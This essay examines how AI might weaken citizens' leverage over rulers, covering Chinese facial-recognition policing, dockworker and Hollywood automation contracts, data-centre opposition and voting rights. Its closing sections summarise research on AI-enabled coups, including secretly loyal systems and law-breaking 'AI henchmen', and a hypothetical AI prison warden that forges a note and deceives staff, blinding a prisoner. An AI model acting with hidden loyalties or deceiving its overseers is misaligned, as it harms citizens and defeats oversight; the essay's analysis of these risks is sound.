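In 1963 black demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama, faced a local government that had kept most of them from voting. The police attacked them with dogs and fire hoses, and photographs of the attacks shocked white people in the North. Northern voters mattered to President Kennedy, who proposed a civil rights bill that June. But the demonstrators also boycotted the city's shops, which depended on their business, so only part of their power came through northern voters.

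In an automated state, people without work might have to reach the remaining soldiers and officials, foreign trading partners, or the engineers who run the machines. An unemployed man whose brother is a police officer could make the first contact.

The chain depends on each group caring about the one before it enough to take risks for it. It would weaken if the people the ruler still needed lived apart from everyone else and had nothing to fear from the same treatment. As AI replaced more people, the chain could also reach fewer people whom the ruler still needed. If machines replaced a hundred thousand police officers, a hundred thousand families would no longer have a relative who could refuse an order. A thousand engineers could have as much power over the ruler as those officers once had, but most citizens would not know any of them.

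Galtung's chain is therefore an answer to the problem, but it is less dependable than a strike, because strikers use their own power while people at the start of the chain have to hope that somebody else will use theirs.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Citizens who still have something to withhold must be able to find each other, agree on a plan and gather without the police arresting their leaders first. AI can interfere with each of these steps.

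The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police bought. Where there was more unrest in one quarter, the police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the next.

Measuring whether the software reduced protest was harder. Police bought most of it in places with a lot of unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that the software causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police purchases do not affect. Some weather conditions make unrest more likely, particularly when people elsewhere in the country are already protesting.

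Weather that favors protest increased unrest less where the police already had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

This is good evidence that the software helped suppress unrest, though places that bought more of it may have differed in ways that Beraja and colleagues did not measure. The software did not end protest, and they do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

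Two of their other findings bear on Emerson's theory. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The purchase made it harder for citizens to gather and reduced the number of officers who might refuse to disperse them. Companies that won police contracts after unrest developed about 49% more software products over the next two years, including commercial ones, so protest indirectly helped to fund better AI.

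### Which side gains more from AI

Organisers can use AI too. A strike committee could run an open model on its own computer to translate leaflets, keep accounts and check labour law without paying staff.

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, argue that governments usually gain more from AI than citizens do because they have more data to use with it. A government holds tax, health and identity records on the whole population, including passport photographs, which activists lack even if they have the same model as the police.

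Chu and colleagues found that advances in AI and communication technology held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. Their theory predicts that these advances will strengthen rulers' control in autocracies and fragile democracies. They study AI together with other technology, so some of the effect may come from ordinary phones and databases. Their explanation is convincing, though, and it would still hold if AI became cheaper, because governments would still have the records.

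PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cautions that the effects vary with a country's institutions and the strength of its civil society. For example, a court that could stop the police from searching health records would reduce the government's advantage.

AI might also make people less inclined to organise. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* suggests that AI could replace some human company and deepen social divisions. People who spend less time together have fewer chances to discover that they share a complaint. This effect is still a prediction, whereas police in China have already used facial recognition against protesters.

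### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) respond to writers who expect AI to find a ruler's opponents before they act. They argue that any such system must make one of two kinds of mistake. It will accuse many innocent people if it treats slight signs of disloyalty as a threat, and miss some real opponents if it waits for stronger signs.

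Their main argument rests on how rare active opponents are. Suppose ten people in a city of a million are planning a revolt, and software judges 99% of people correctly. It will probably find all ten or nearly all, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand people it flags will be a real plotter. A stricter setting might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss four of the ten plotters.

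Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can never remove this choice. But it could make the choice much easier. Suppose a second system examined everyone the first had flagged and was also right 99% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, about 100 innocent people would remain on the list, along with nearly all the plotters. In practice, the mistakes would often be related, because both systems may flag somebody with unusual habits. People also learn to avoid behavior that gets them flagged, for instance by using code words or leaving their phones at home.

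False alarms would also matter less to a ruler who did not need his people. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false alarms to waste police time, create grievances and damage the government's legitimacy. But a ruler who no longer relied on the 10,000 innocent suspects for work and taxes would lose less by locking them up, so he might choose the setting that accused more people.

The software is better at recognising people the police already know. This is a serious problem for strikes, since a few organisers often do most of the planning, and a government that wants to arrest a union's committee does not need to predict who is on it.

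Large crowds are harder to stop this way. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules by holding up blank sheets of paper. Despite its vast surveillance system, the government struggled to contain so many people at once. In early December it dropped most of the rules, which were also damaging the economy. It later detained some of the protesters.

Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet millions of people joined protests in January 2026. The regime still needed men who were willing to shoot protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

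Surveillance can also work by frightening people who are not being watched. Few will join a strike if they think the police know everything and expect everybody else to stay at home for the same reason. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people lose this fear once they see the system make mistakes. They want activists to publicise such failures. That could help people organise, but it would also mislead them if the software had since improved.

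### Two different losses

Citizens can lose the means to organise while the ruler still needs them. In Poland about ten million people joined Solidarity, a trade union independent of the communist state, after strikes in 1980. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, imprisoned thousands of activists and later banned the union. But it still needed Polish workers. New strikes in 1988 and the Soviet Union's growing reluctance to intervene helped persuade the government to negotiate with Solidarity, which won a partly free election the next year.

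Solidarity's members could rebuild their organisation because they could still stop the shipyards and mines. Even while the union was banned, people could work slowly or badly without a leader telling them to. The Jarrow marchers, by contrast, were free to organise, but organising could not create demand for shipbuilders.

The two losses therefore call for different remedies. Private messaging, limits on facial recognition and unions that meet in person all help people act together. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom police had found with the help of the Moscow metro's cameras. Russia no longer accepted the court's authority, but the ruling still guides courts in other European countries.

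None of these measures would give people back anything the ruler needs that they could withhold. If AI could do all the work of the tax office, even a strike by every clerk would win nothing unless somebody kept the ruler from using the AI.

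## Denying rulers a substitute, and the suppliers they come to need

The clerks in the tax office could strike for a rule against the AI instead of for higher pay. That strike would also fall under Emerson's fourth operation, which covers any way of denying the stronger party alternatives, not just coalitions.

Emerson leans towards the view that people value a physicist above a plumber because physicists are harder to replace, rather than because their work is more important. If he is right, a group can gain power by becoming harder to replace, even if it gets no better at its work. Suppose AI could do 80% of a job but a rule limited it to 50%. By the earlier formula, the ruler's dependence on the people who do that job would rise from 2 to 5.

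Citizens can also leave the substitute in place and take a share of it. That gives them an income, but it gives them power over the ruler only if they can withhold the substitute from him.

### The dockers' contract

In October 2024 some 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. Fortune (2025) reports that they went back to work when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but that the truce would hold only if the two sides also settled a dispute about automation by 15 January. The union feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members. They reached a deal a week before the deadline.

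The terms are in USMX's *Master Contract*, an agreement between the port employers' association and the International Longshoremen's Association that runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals, but defines them as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a few human supervisors might be allowed. Its rules on remotely operated cranes probably protect more jobs. Employers may use these cranes to stack containers in the yard, but not to load or unload ships. Each newly installed yard crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

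An employer who wants other new technology must notify the union in writing before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to try, and then an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine and bargain over it, but cannot veto it. An employer who breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day. A large terminal could probably afford that, so the more serious sanction is that the union may stop work if the employer refuses to admit the violation.

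The contract also continues a much older bargain over shipping containers, a substitute that did away with most of the work of handling loose cargo. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty of up to $1 a ton on containers that union members did not pack or unpack, and they added two more royalties in the 1970s. Two of the three supplement the dockers' wages, and the other pays for their health care. The royalties give dockers a share of the savings from containers but no say over how many pass through the port.

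On the West Coast, by contrast, the dockers' union agreed in 2008 to let employers automate terminals in return for substantial benefits, and that right is still in the contract, according to the employers' group there, the Pacific Maritime Association (2025). The East Coast ban lapses in 2030 unless both sides renew it. Permission is likely to last longer than a ban, because employers who have paid for an automated terminal are unlikely to agree to dismantle it.

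Donald Trump helped the East Coast dockers. Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance* reports that the union's president, Harold Daggett, called Trump's support key. Trump, then president-elect, met Daggett that December and afterwards posted that port automation would do too much harm to American workers. A ruler who did not care what dockers thought of him might have backed the employers.

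### Actors, writers and their copies

Hollywood's actors and writers both went on strike in 2023 but reached new agreements in 2026 without striking. More than 90% of the actors who voted approved their contract in June, though only about 19% of those eligible voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The actors' contract runs until 30 June 2030.

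The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement's limits on "synthetics", AI-generated figures that look like real actors but copy nobody in particular. Producers agree that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, including by comparison with a digital copy of a real actor. They must also give the union notice and bargain. If they break these promises, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the pay a human actor would have received. How well these terms protect actors will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value", including whether they count lower costs.

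Another clause is a clear example of denying an employer a substitute. Producers may not use an actor's digital copy during a strike if they would need that actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio could finish a film with a copy of a striking actor, who would in effect be breaking her own strike. But the rule covers only copies of real performers, not synthetics.

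The writers' agreement runs until 1 May 2030. It keeps the protections against AI that writers won in 2023, according to WGA (2026), the Writers Guild of America's own summary. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now tell the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. This right to ask is much weaker than a right to refuse, and it is hard to use after training because a writer cannot take a script back out of a model.

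These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A new studio could make films entirely with synthetic performers and sell them to the same audience. The dockers are better placed, because their contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, and a shipping line cannot avoid it by sailing to the next harbour.

### Posts that only people may hold

A law can stop every employer at once from replacing workers with machines. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so attendants still fill drivers' tanks there decades after machines made them unnecessary elsewhere. But the attendants have little power, because a station owner can still replace any of them with another person. A job reserved for humans gives the worker power only if suitable workers are scarce, act together or are hard to dismiss.

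Some newer laws protect people who are subject to a decision. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In California, a health insurer cannot let software alone refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, because a licensed professional must make that decision.

The danger is that officials keep their posts but stop deciding anything. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that approving a polished draft takes much less effort than checking the records behind it. Officials who use AI to sort documents and draft decisions may therefore keep the right to sign while the real choices happen earlier. An inspector who approves 400 machine-written tax assessments a day is unlikely to notice an unjust one.

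The number of posts a law reserves for people matters less to citizens than whether those people have time to disagree and can do so without losing their jobs. A rule that only a human officer may order police to open fire would protect citizens more than a rule that kept a thousand clerks employed. But the ruler might be able to repeal either rule.

### Taxing or owning AI

Holmes wants the public to have a claim on the wealth that automation produces, through taxes and democratic control of the infrastructure AI runs on. These two measures affect a ruler's dependence differently. A tax on AI companies, such as the token tax discussed earlier, brings in money that citizens cannot withhold.

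Public ownership may have the same drawback, since "public" often means that the government is in charge. Oil's damage to democracy, for example, appeared after governments had taken the profits from foreign companies, and those governments also said they were acting for the nation. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists government-run data centres among the ways a state can weaken AI companies, but these data centres would also strengthen a ruler against his citizens.

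Ownership would work as denial only if it kept the machines or their earnings out of the ruler's hands. Alaska did part of this with oil. A 1976 constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund whose capital politicians cannot spend, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend from its earnings. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. A similar fund could hold shares in AI companies. If citizens controlled its shareholder votes, they might also gain some influence over whom the companies served.

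### Permission to build

AI companies also need somewhere to put their computers. Holmes describes a county in northern Virginia where a family's electricity bill has doubled and a data centre uses more power than the town beside it. He calls local permission one of the last forms of leverage left to people in an economy whose assets they do not own.

Most Americans don't want an AI data center built near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed one in their area in March 2026, 48% strongly. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power station in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found 61% opposed that summer, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's March figure was 22 points higher than Annenberg's, so the level probably depends on how the pollsters ask, and the rise within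 Annenberg's surveys is more informative.

Some places have acted on this feeling. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, and St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering new ones for a year. Chandler, also in Arizona, turned one down that December. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

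When a town refuses a project, the developer often just moves it elsewhere. Tucson's developer went on with its plans outside the city limits. Suppose a company needs 5 sites and 20 towns have suitable land. If 14 refuse, the company can still choose among the other 6, which may compete to offer it the lowest taxes. Like the two children who bid against each other for a playmate, the towns would have to act together to change their position.

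People's reasons for objecting also make their consent easier to buy. Half of the opponents Gallup asked mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned costs such as higher bills. A company that recycled its water and paid for its own power station would answer many of these complaints without giving anybody a say over what the AI did.

Holmes points out that local permission counts "only so long as it must be asked for", and he names three powers that can override a refusal. Eminent domain lets a government buy land from an owner who does not want to sell. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take people's homes for a private development, though many states then restricted such purchases. Congress could also pass a law taking decisions about sites away from local councils. And in an emergency the federal government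 can issue orders about how the electricity grid is run.

Even a successful moratorium might not deny AI to the ruler. It would make computing scarcer for everyone, but a government can usually get what it needs first. If shops and schools went short while the police kept all the computing they wanted, citizens would mainly have denied AI to themselves. Towns therefore do better to trade permission to build for conditions, such as public reporting on who uses the computers. A town loses most of its leverage when the building opens, so a permit that expired after ten years would give it a second chance to bargain.

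### Why citizens have to act early

People can win a restriction on a substitute only if they already have some power, and that power usually comes from the work the substitute would do. If machines could do most of the dockers' work by 2030, the employers might wait out a strike instead of renewing the ban.

The dockers', actors' and writers' agreements all expire within five months of each other in 2030. Employers can spend the years before then designing equipment to install as soon as the restrictions end. A law can last longer than a contract, and a constitutional rule longer still, but citizens need more power to win either one.

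Acting early has drawbacks. Port operators argue that American ports already lag behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore, according to Fortune, and customers pay for slow ports. A general ban on AI would also deny people better medicine and quicker answers from their own government, and it would be hard to maintain while other countries went ahead with AI. Citizens have most to gain from restricting AI in the few jobs where a refusal can stop a ruler, such as arresting people, counting votes and commanding soldiers. AI has so far replaced few of these workers, so they still have bargaining power.

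### Soldiers bought from abroad

When citizens fail to keep a ruler from finding a substitute for them, he may still become dependent on somebody else. Many medieval Muslim rulers came to depend on mamluks, slave soldiers whom they bought as boys in non-Muslim lands and trained for war. The boys had no relatives among the local population, so they seemed unlikely to take its side.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power before 1500. Their reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to outlast Muslim sultans, and the gap grew over time.

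Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings got their soldiers through local lords, who could demand limits on royal power in return. Sultans with mamluks could do without local notables, who therefore had much less to bargain with. Emerson's theory predicts this loss for people whom a substitute replaces. But the kings who had to accept limits on their power generally kept their thrones for longer than the sultans who escaped them.

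The soldiers learned how much their masters needed them. In the 830s the caliph al-Mu'tasim built a new capital at Samarra, in modern Iraq, partly to house his Turkish slave troops. In 861 some of these troops murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Over the next nine years rival groups of soldiers installed and removed four more caliphs. In Egypt, mamluks killed the sultan in 1250 and soon took the throne. Blaydes describes how they ruled until 1517 and collectively controlled most of the country's farmland, giving individuals plots that could be taken back.

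A comparison of two regions cannot prove that slave armies shortened reigns. Western European kingdoms also increasingly passed the crown to the eldest son, which left fewer brothers and uncles with a claim to it. Still, the murders at Samarra show directly how a ruler can escape one group's demands and end up at the mercy of another.

### The people behind the AI

A ruler who replaces officials with AI can, for a time, get the same work from either source, which strengthens him against both. Suppose he values the work at 10, and either the officials or an AI company could do 80% of it. By the earlier formula, his dependence on each is 2, because he can turn to the other. If he then closes the offices and the officials lose their skills, they might manage only 20% of the work. His dependence on the company would then rise to 8, while his dependence on the officials would stay at 2.

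He can reduce it again by finding other suppliers. If four companies sold equally good AI, he could dismiss any one of them as easily as he once dismissed a clerk. A single company that was well ahead of its rivals, or several that agreed on common terms, would have much more power over him.

The AI companies also depend on suppliers. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Few rulers can give orders to either. But chips keep working after a manufacturer stops selling them, so a refusal to sell would take effect slowly. An electricity supplier could stop a data centre at once, but a power station cannot leave the country and the state often controls the grid. Singh and Reuel suggest that a government could make an AI company comply just by threatening to cut off its power. The company might threaten to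 move abroad in response.

A company's staff can also refuse. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. They succeeded because hardly anyone else could do their work and because Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made their threat credible. If AI could do AI research, the staff would lose this power in the same way as everyone else.

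Niu describes a less obvious way to gain power over a ruler. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors found their civil service too slow for military orders and began sending those orders through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs started as messengers but later decided which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. A ruler who reads AI-written summaries depends in a similar way on whoever decides what the AI leaves out, and he may not notice because nobody has refused him anything.

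### A quarrel over permitted uses

In a public dispute in February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. It already used them on classified networks. Anthropic would not drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces may lawfully use a tool. They threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

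When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

Neither side depended completely on the other. The department could punish Anthropic because other companies were willing to take its place. But it allowed itself up to six months to stop using Anthropic's models, which suggests that they were hard to replace quickly. Anthropic could refuse because most of its income came from other customers. A company that sold only to the state would have been in a much weaker position.

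### Whether suppliers would side with citizens

One of Anthropic's limits would have protected ordinary Americans who had no part in the negotiation. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same limits, even though their companies stood to win the work. OpenAI had said from the start that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Within days, after criticism from customers and staff, it added more explicit wording. In September 2025 Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

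These cases show that suppliers sometimes refuse on behalf of people whom the ruler does not need, as Galtung hoped the later links in his chain would. Engineers have reason to refuse because their families live under the same government, and companies because their customers might leave in disgust. A company with millions of paying users depends on citizens in a way that the mamluks never did.

But that dependence would shrink if most people lost their incomes to AI, because they would have less to spend. Suppliers also want things from the ruler, such as contracts, land and electricity, which he can offer in exchange for their silence. The mamluks used their power to get pay and land for themselves, and Blaydes and Chaney give no sign that local notables gained from it. A company that could bring down a government might demand lower taxes rather than fair elections.

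The Defense Department's complaint also has some merit. Citizens do not elect the heads of AI companies and cannot vote them out. A chief executive who can refuse an unjust order could also refuse a just one, and a country that let him decide which orders were just would have replaced one ruler with another. Citizens gain most when a supplier's refusal gives them time to use their own powers, such as suing the government or voting it out.

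### When the ruler owns the AI

A ruler may try to stop depending on his suppliers by taking control of the AI himself. He could nationalise a company, or copy its model onto his own computers. This would remove the company's right to refuse, along with any limits it had set. He would still need people to maintain the system, at least until AI could do that too, and others to supply electricity and new chips. Each of these groups would be smaller and easier to watch than a civil service.

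Legal ownership did not make the mamluks obedient, because they still wanted pay and safety, and they had weapons. Whether AI would be different depends on whether it had aims of its own and how well its makers could control it. Without reliable control, the ruler would need another party he could not command, but with it he would have an army that, unlike the mamluks, would never choose his successor.

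Citizens would have most to fear from a reliably obedient AI system. No one along the chain of command could protect them by refusing an order, and a ruler who needed no supplier would have no reason to listen to one. Developers could reduce this danger by building AI to obey the law rather than its owner, but they would have to do so before the ruler took control, while he still needed them.

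## Votes and legal limits as a standing coalition

A president who owned a perfectly obedient AI system would still have to win the next election. AI may be able to do the work of clerks and soldiers, but it cannot vote. Citizens of a democracy might therefore keep some power over their ruler even if he no longer needed their work.

Retired people show that this hold can be real. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians are afraid to offend them. In May 2017 Britain's governing Conservatives proposed making more old people pay for care at home out of the value of their houses. The prime minister, Theresa May, changed the plan four days later, in the middle of an election campaign.

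Votes could even restore balance, as recognition did in the earlier example. If a ruler's dependence on citizens had fallen to 2, but his desire to stay in office had a strength of 6 and only votes could keep him there, his dependence would return to 8.

But a ruler wants votes because they give him office, and he may be able to keep it without them. He can falsify the count, ban his rivals or refuse to leave. If these methods could do 80% of what votes do for him, his dependence would be only 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. AI would then have replaced votes indirectly, by making it easier to rule without them. Holding elections also doesn't prove that a ruler needs to win them fairly. *Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu 2024) cites a count in which more than 80% of authoritarian regimes held elections.

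How much power votes give citizens therefore depends on what would happen to a ruler who ignored the result.

### The dean and his car

Emerson discusses a similar case on a smaller scale. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers expect it too and would side with the dean. But they would support a lecturer whom the dean punished for refusing to polish the dean's private car.

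Emerson concludes that authority is power limited by a coalition. In his example, a dean speaks for the whole faculty when he asks its members for grades, but not when he asks them to clean his car. He is also obliged to collect the grades, because the faculty gave him the post for such purposes. The faculty can act as a coalition without meeting or signing anything, because each member knows roughly who would support or oppose the dean if he made a given demand.

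On this view, a constitution works the same way. It describes a coalition that forms whenever a ruler breaks a limit and that hardly anyone notices otherwise. A president can collect taxes because most people would side with him against a tax dodger, but he can't cancel an election if most people, including most soldiers and officials, would side against him.

The coalition can also fail to protect people. Emerson notes that the sociologist C. Wright Mills described legitimation as something rulers do, for instance when they claim to act for God or for the will of the people. Emerson answers that legitimation still means gathering collective support against a challenger. A popular president can gather that support against a judge, and a majority may not mind when he breaks the law to harm people it dislikes.

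### Who would turn up

Citizens of a large country disagree about what their ruler may do, and most violations of rights hurt only some of them. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens whose interests differ. He argues that democracy is stable only if respecting its limits is in officials' own interest.

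Suppose a ruler unlawfully takes something worth 3 from half of the citizens. Each half loses 1 by protesting, and the protest succeeds only if both halves join in. The victims would gain 3 − 1 = 2 from a joint protest, but the others would only lose 1. The others have a selfish reason to join only if they think that letting the ruler get away with it would add more than a one in three chance of losing 3 themselves. The ruler can make them less likely to join by giving them part of what he took.

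If automated policing raised the loss from protesting to 2, the added risk would have to be more than two in three. If the loss rose above 3, even the victims would do better to stay at home, so nobody would have a selfish reason to defend the constitution, even though its text would be unchanged.

Regular elections can make it easier for citizens to coordinate. As Fearon (2011) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, people see different signs of how well a government is performing, so an angry citizen cannot tell how many others are angry. But everybody can see on the same day that a ruler has cancelled an election or blatantly rigged one. Because people know the election dates and rules in advance, a breach gives them a common signal to rebel, and a ruler who expects a rebellion has a reason to hold the election and accept the result.

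The signal is much weaker if people can't agree whether fraud took place. A ruler who used AI to produce convincing false evidence on both sides might only need to leave enough people unsure, without persuading anybody that he had won.

### Rights that lapse and rights that last

Holmes argues that citizens can withhold "labor, taxes, sons, or votes", but that each gives them leverage only while somebody needs it. On this view, the vote could become a favour granted by rulers who no longer need it.

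Louisiana's history supports his argument. After the American Civil War, black men in the South gained the vote, and the Republican Party relied on them to win elections there. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. But by the 1890s the Republicans could win national elections without the South, and the federal government had largely stopped protecting black voters. In 1898 Louisiana adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests designed to exclude them. Although the amendment remained in force, the number of black voters on the state's register fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

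The same case counts against a simpler version of the argument, that people keep their votes as long as their work is needed. Southern landowners needed black workers as much in 1904 as before, but the workers still lost their votes. People can stop being needed for their votes while still being needed for their work, and the reverse can also happen.

Rights can also outlast a need that citizens once met. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, then lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. Von Knebel distinguishes why democracies arise from why they last. Once established, they may survive because they tend to grow richer, win more of their wars and make better-informed decisions. These advantages give even a selfish elite some reason to keep democracy, though von Knebel expects AI to weaken several of them.

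Having the vote may also help people organise to defend it. In *Peasants into Citizens*, Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024) use differences in who could vote in French local elections under the July Monarchy (1830–1848) to argue that gaining the vote drew ordinary people into politics and made them better able to mobilise. A government that wanted to take the vote back would then face parties and associations that had not existed when it granted the vote.

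Such defences often fail. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, cite research in which the median democracy lasted sixteen years. Von Knebel cites a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a complete breakdown. Rights can outlast the need that produced them, but the record gives no reason to think they do so automatically.

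### Was the vote won or given?

If rulers granted the vote because they needed something from citizens, citizens might lose it when that need ends. In *Conquered or Granted?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) examined why the vote was extended, using data on the whole world since the first representative institutions. He found that poorer classes mostly won the vote by threatening revolution if they stayed excluded. Parties then treated votes for women largely as a way to win elections.

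His results count against the theory that rulers gave men the vote to fill their armies. Neither the size of a country's armed forces nor their growth in the following year affected whether it extended the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) also argue that the threat of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. This is hard to test because no one can directly measure how frightened a government was. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen instead used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could alarm a government whatever was happening at home. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, such events made reform more likely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

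Not everyone agrees that fear of revolt was decisive. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes Roger Congleton as observing that governments passed liberal reforms under existing constitutional rules, often without a large revolt beforehand, and that some large demonstrations achieved nothing. The lack of revolts is weaker evidence than it seems, since a government that gives way to a threat in time will not have one. Von Knebel also has doubts, partly because heavily armed populations are not more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since unarmed crowds have brought down many governments.

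Women got the vote in more varied ways. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that 44% of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men had the vote. In those countries, politicians who faced competition supported reform if they expected women to vote for them. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage.

The vote came partly from rulers' need to avoid revolution and partly from competing parties' need for more votes. AI could weaken the first need, because a ruler with automated police has less to fear from revolution. It would not directly affect the second. Parties in a close contest want more votes even in an economy that needs no workers, as long as the contest decides who governs.

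In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people threatening revolution want the vote because it is harder to take back than a promise of money, which is also why the soldiers discussed earlier wanted it. Przeworski's study can't show how much harder it is, because he left out the cases in which countries took the vote away from people who had it.

### Making a ruler obey the result

Judges and electoral commissions have no armies, so they depend on others to enforce their decisions. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower then took the Guard out of the governor's control and sent about a thousand paratroopers, who enforced the same court order by escorting the pupils inside.

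Enforcing the law against the person who commands the soldiers is harder. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members climbed fences to get in while citizens blocked the soldiers outside. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag the members from the chamber, and many soldiers moved slowly. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of the soldiers and police with allowing parliament to vote quickly.

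This was an example of Emerson's coalition. Those soldiers would have obeyed an order to defend the border, but many would not do much to help a president shut down the parliament. Some may have cared about democracy, and others may have expected to go to prison if the attempt failed. Each soldier who held back also gave the next one more reason to think it would fail.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that an aspiring dictator could avoid such refusals by using "AI henchmen", AI agents that would break the law for whoever directs them. Such an agent has no career to lose and cannot go to prison. Unless its designers gave it some other reason to obey the law, it would do so only to keep its master out of trouble. If agents like these had surrounded the parliament in Seoul instead of human soldiers, none of them would have held the operation back by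 moving slowly.

### Coups that need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has until now needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state might use it to seize power, but so might a military commander or the head of an AI company.

They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly make a system loyal to himself during its development, so that it worked normally in government until he called on it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI so capable at planning, hacking or designing weapons that no one else could resist them.

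Proposed remedies for AI-assisted coups are meant to restore the need for several people to agree. Developers and governments would make rules against using AI for a coup and build systems that refuse to help with one. Independent experts would check systems for hidden loyalties, and no single person would control the most capable ones.

This argument applies to AI that could do most of the work of an army or a government. By late 2026 no state had such a system, and people still guarded parliaments and counted votes. But the danger could arise well before everyone lost their jobs. Far fewer people determine whether a coup succeeds than work in an economy, so a ruler would have fewer people to replace.

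### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even when nobody is likely to find out. An agent would be loyal to the person it worked for only within the law. They want this most in government, where they would bar an agent from certain posts unless it had been shown to follow the law reliably.

They illustrate the need for this with an AI prison warden in the United States that forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner from getting his medicine. The prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. He could have sued a human warden, and the state would probably have paid. He can't sue the AI, because the civil rights law he would use applies only to "persons". The AI deceived the staff, so they are not to blame, and in some states he can't sue the state either, which leaves him with no remedy.

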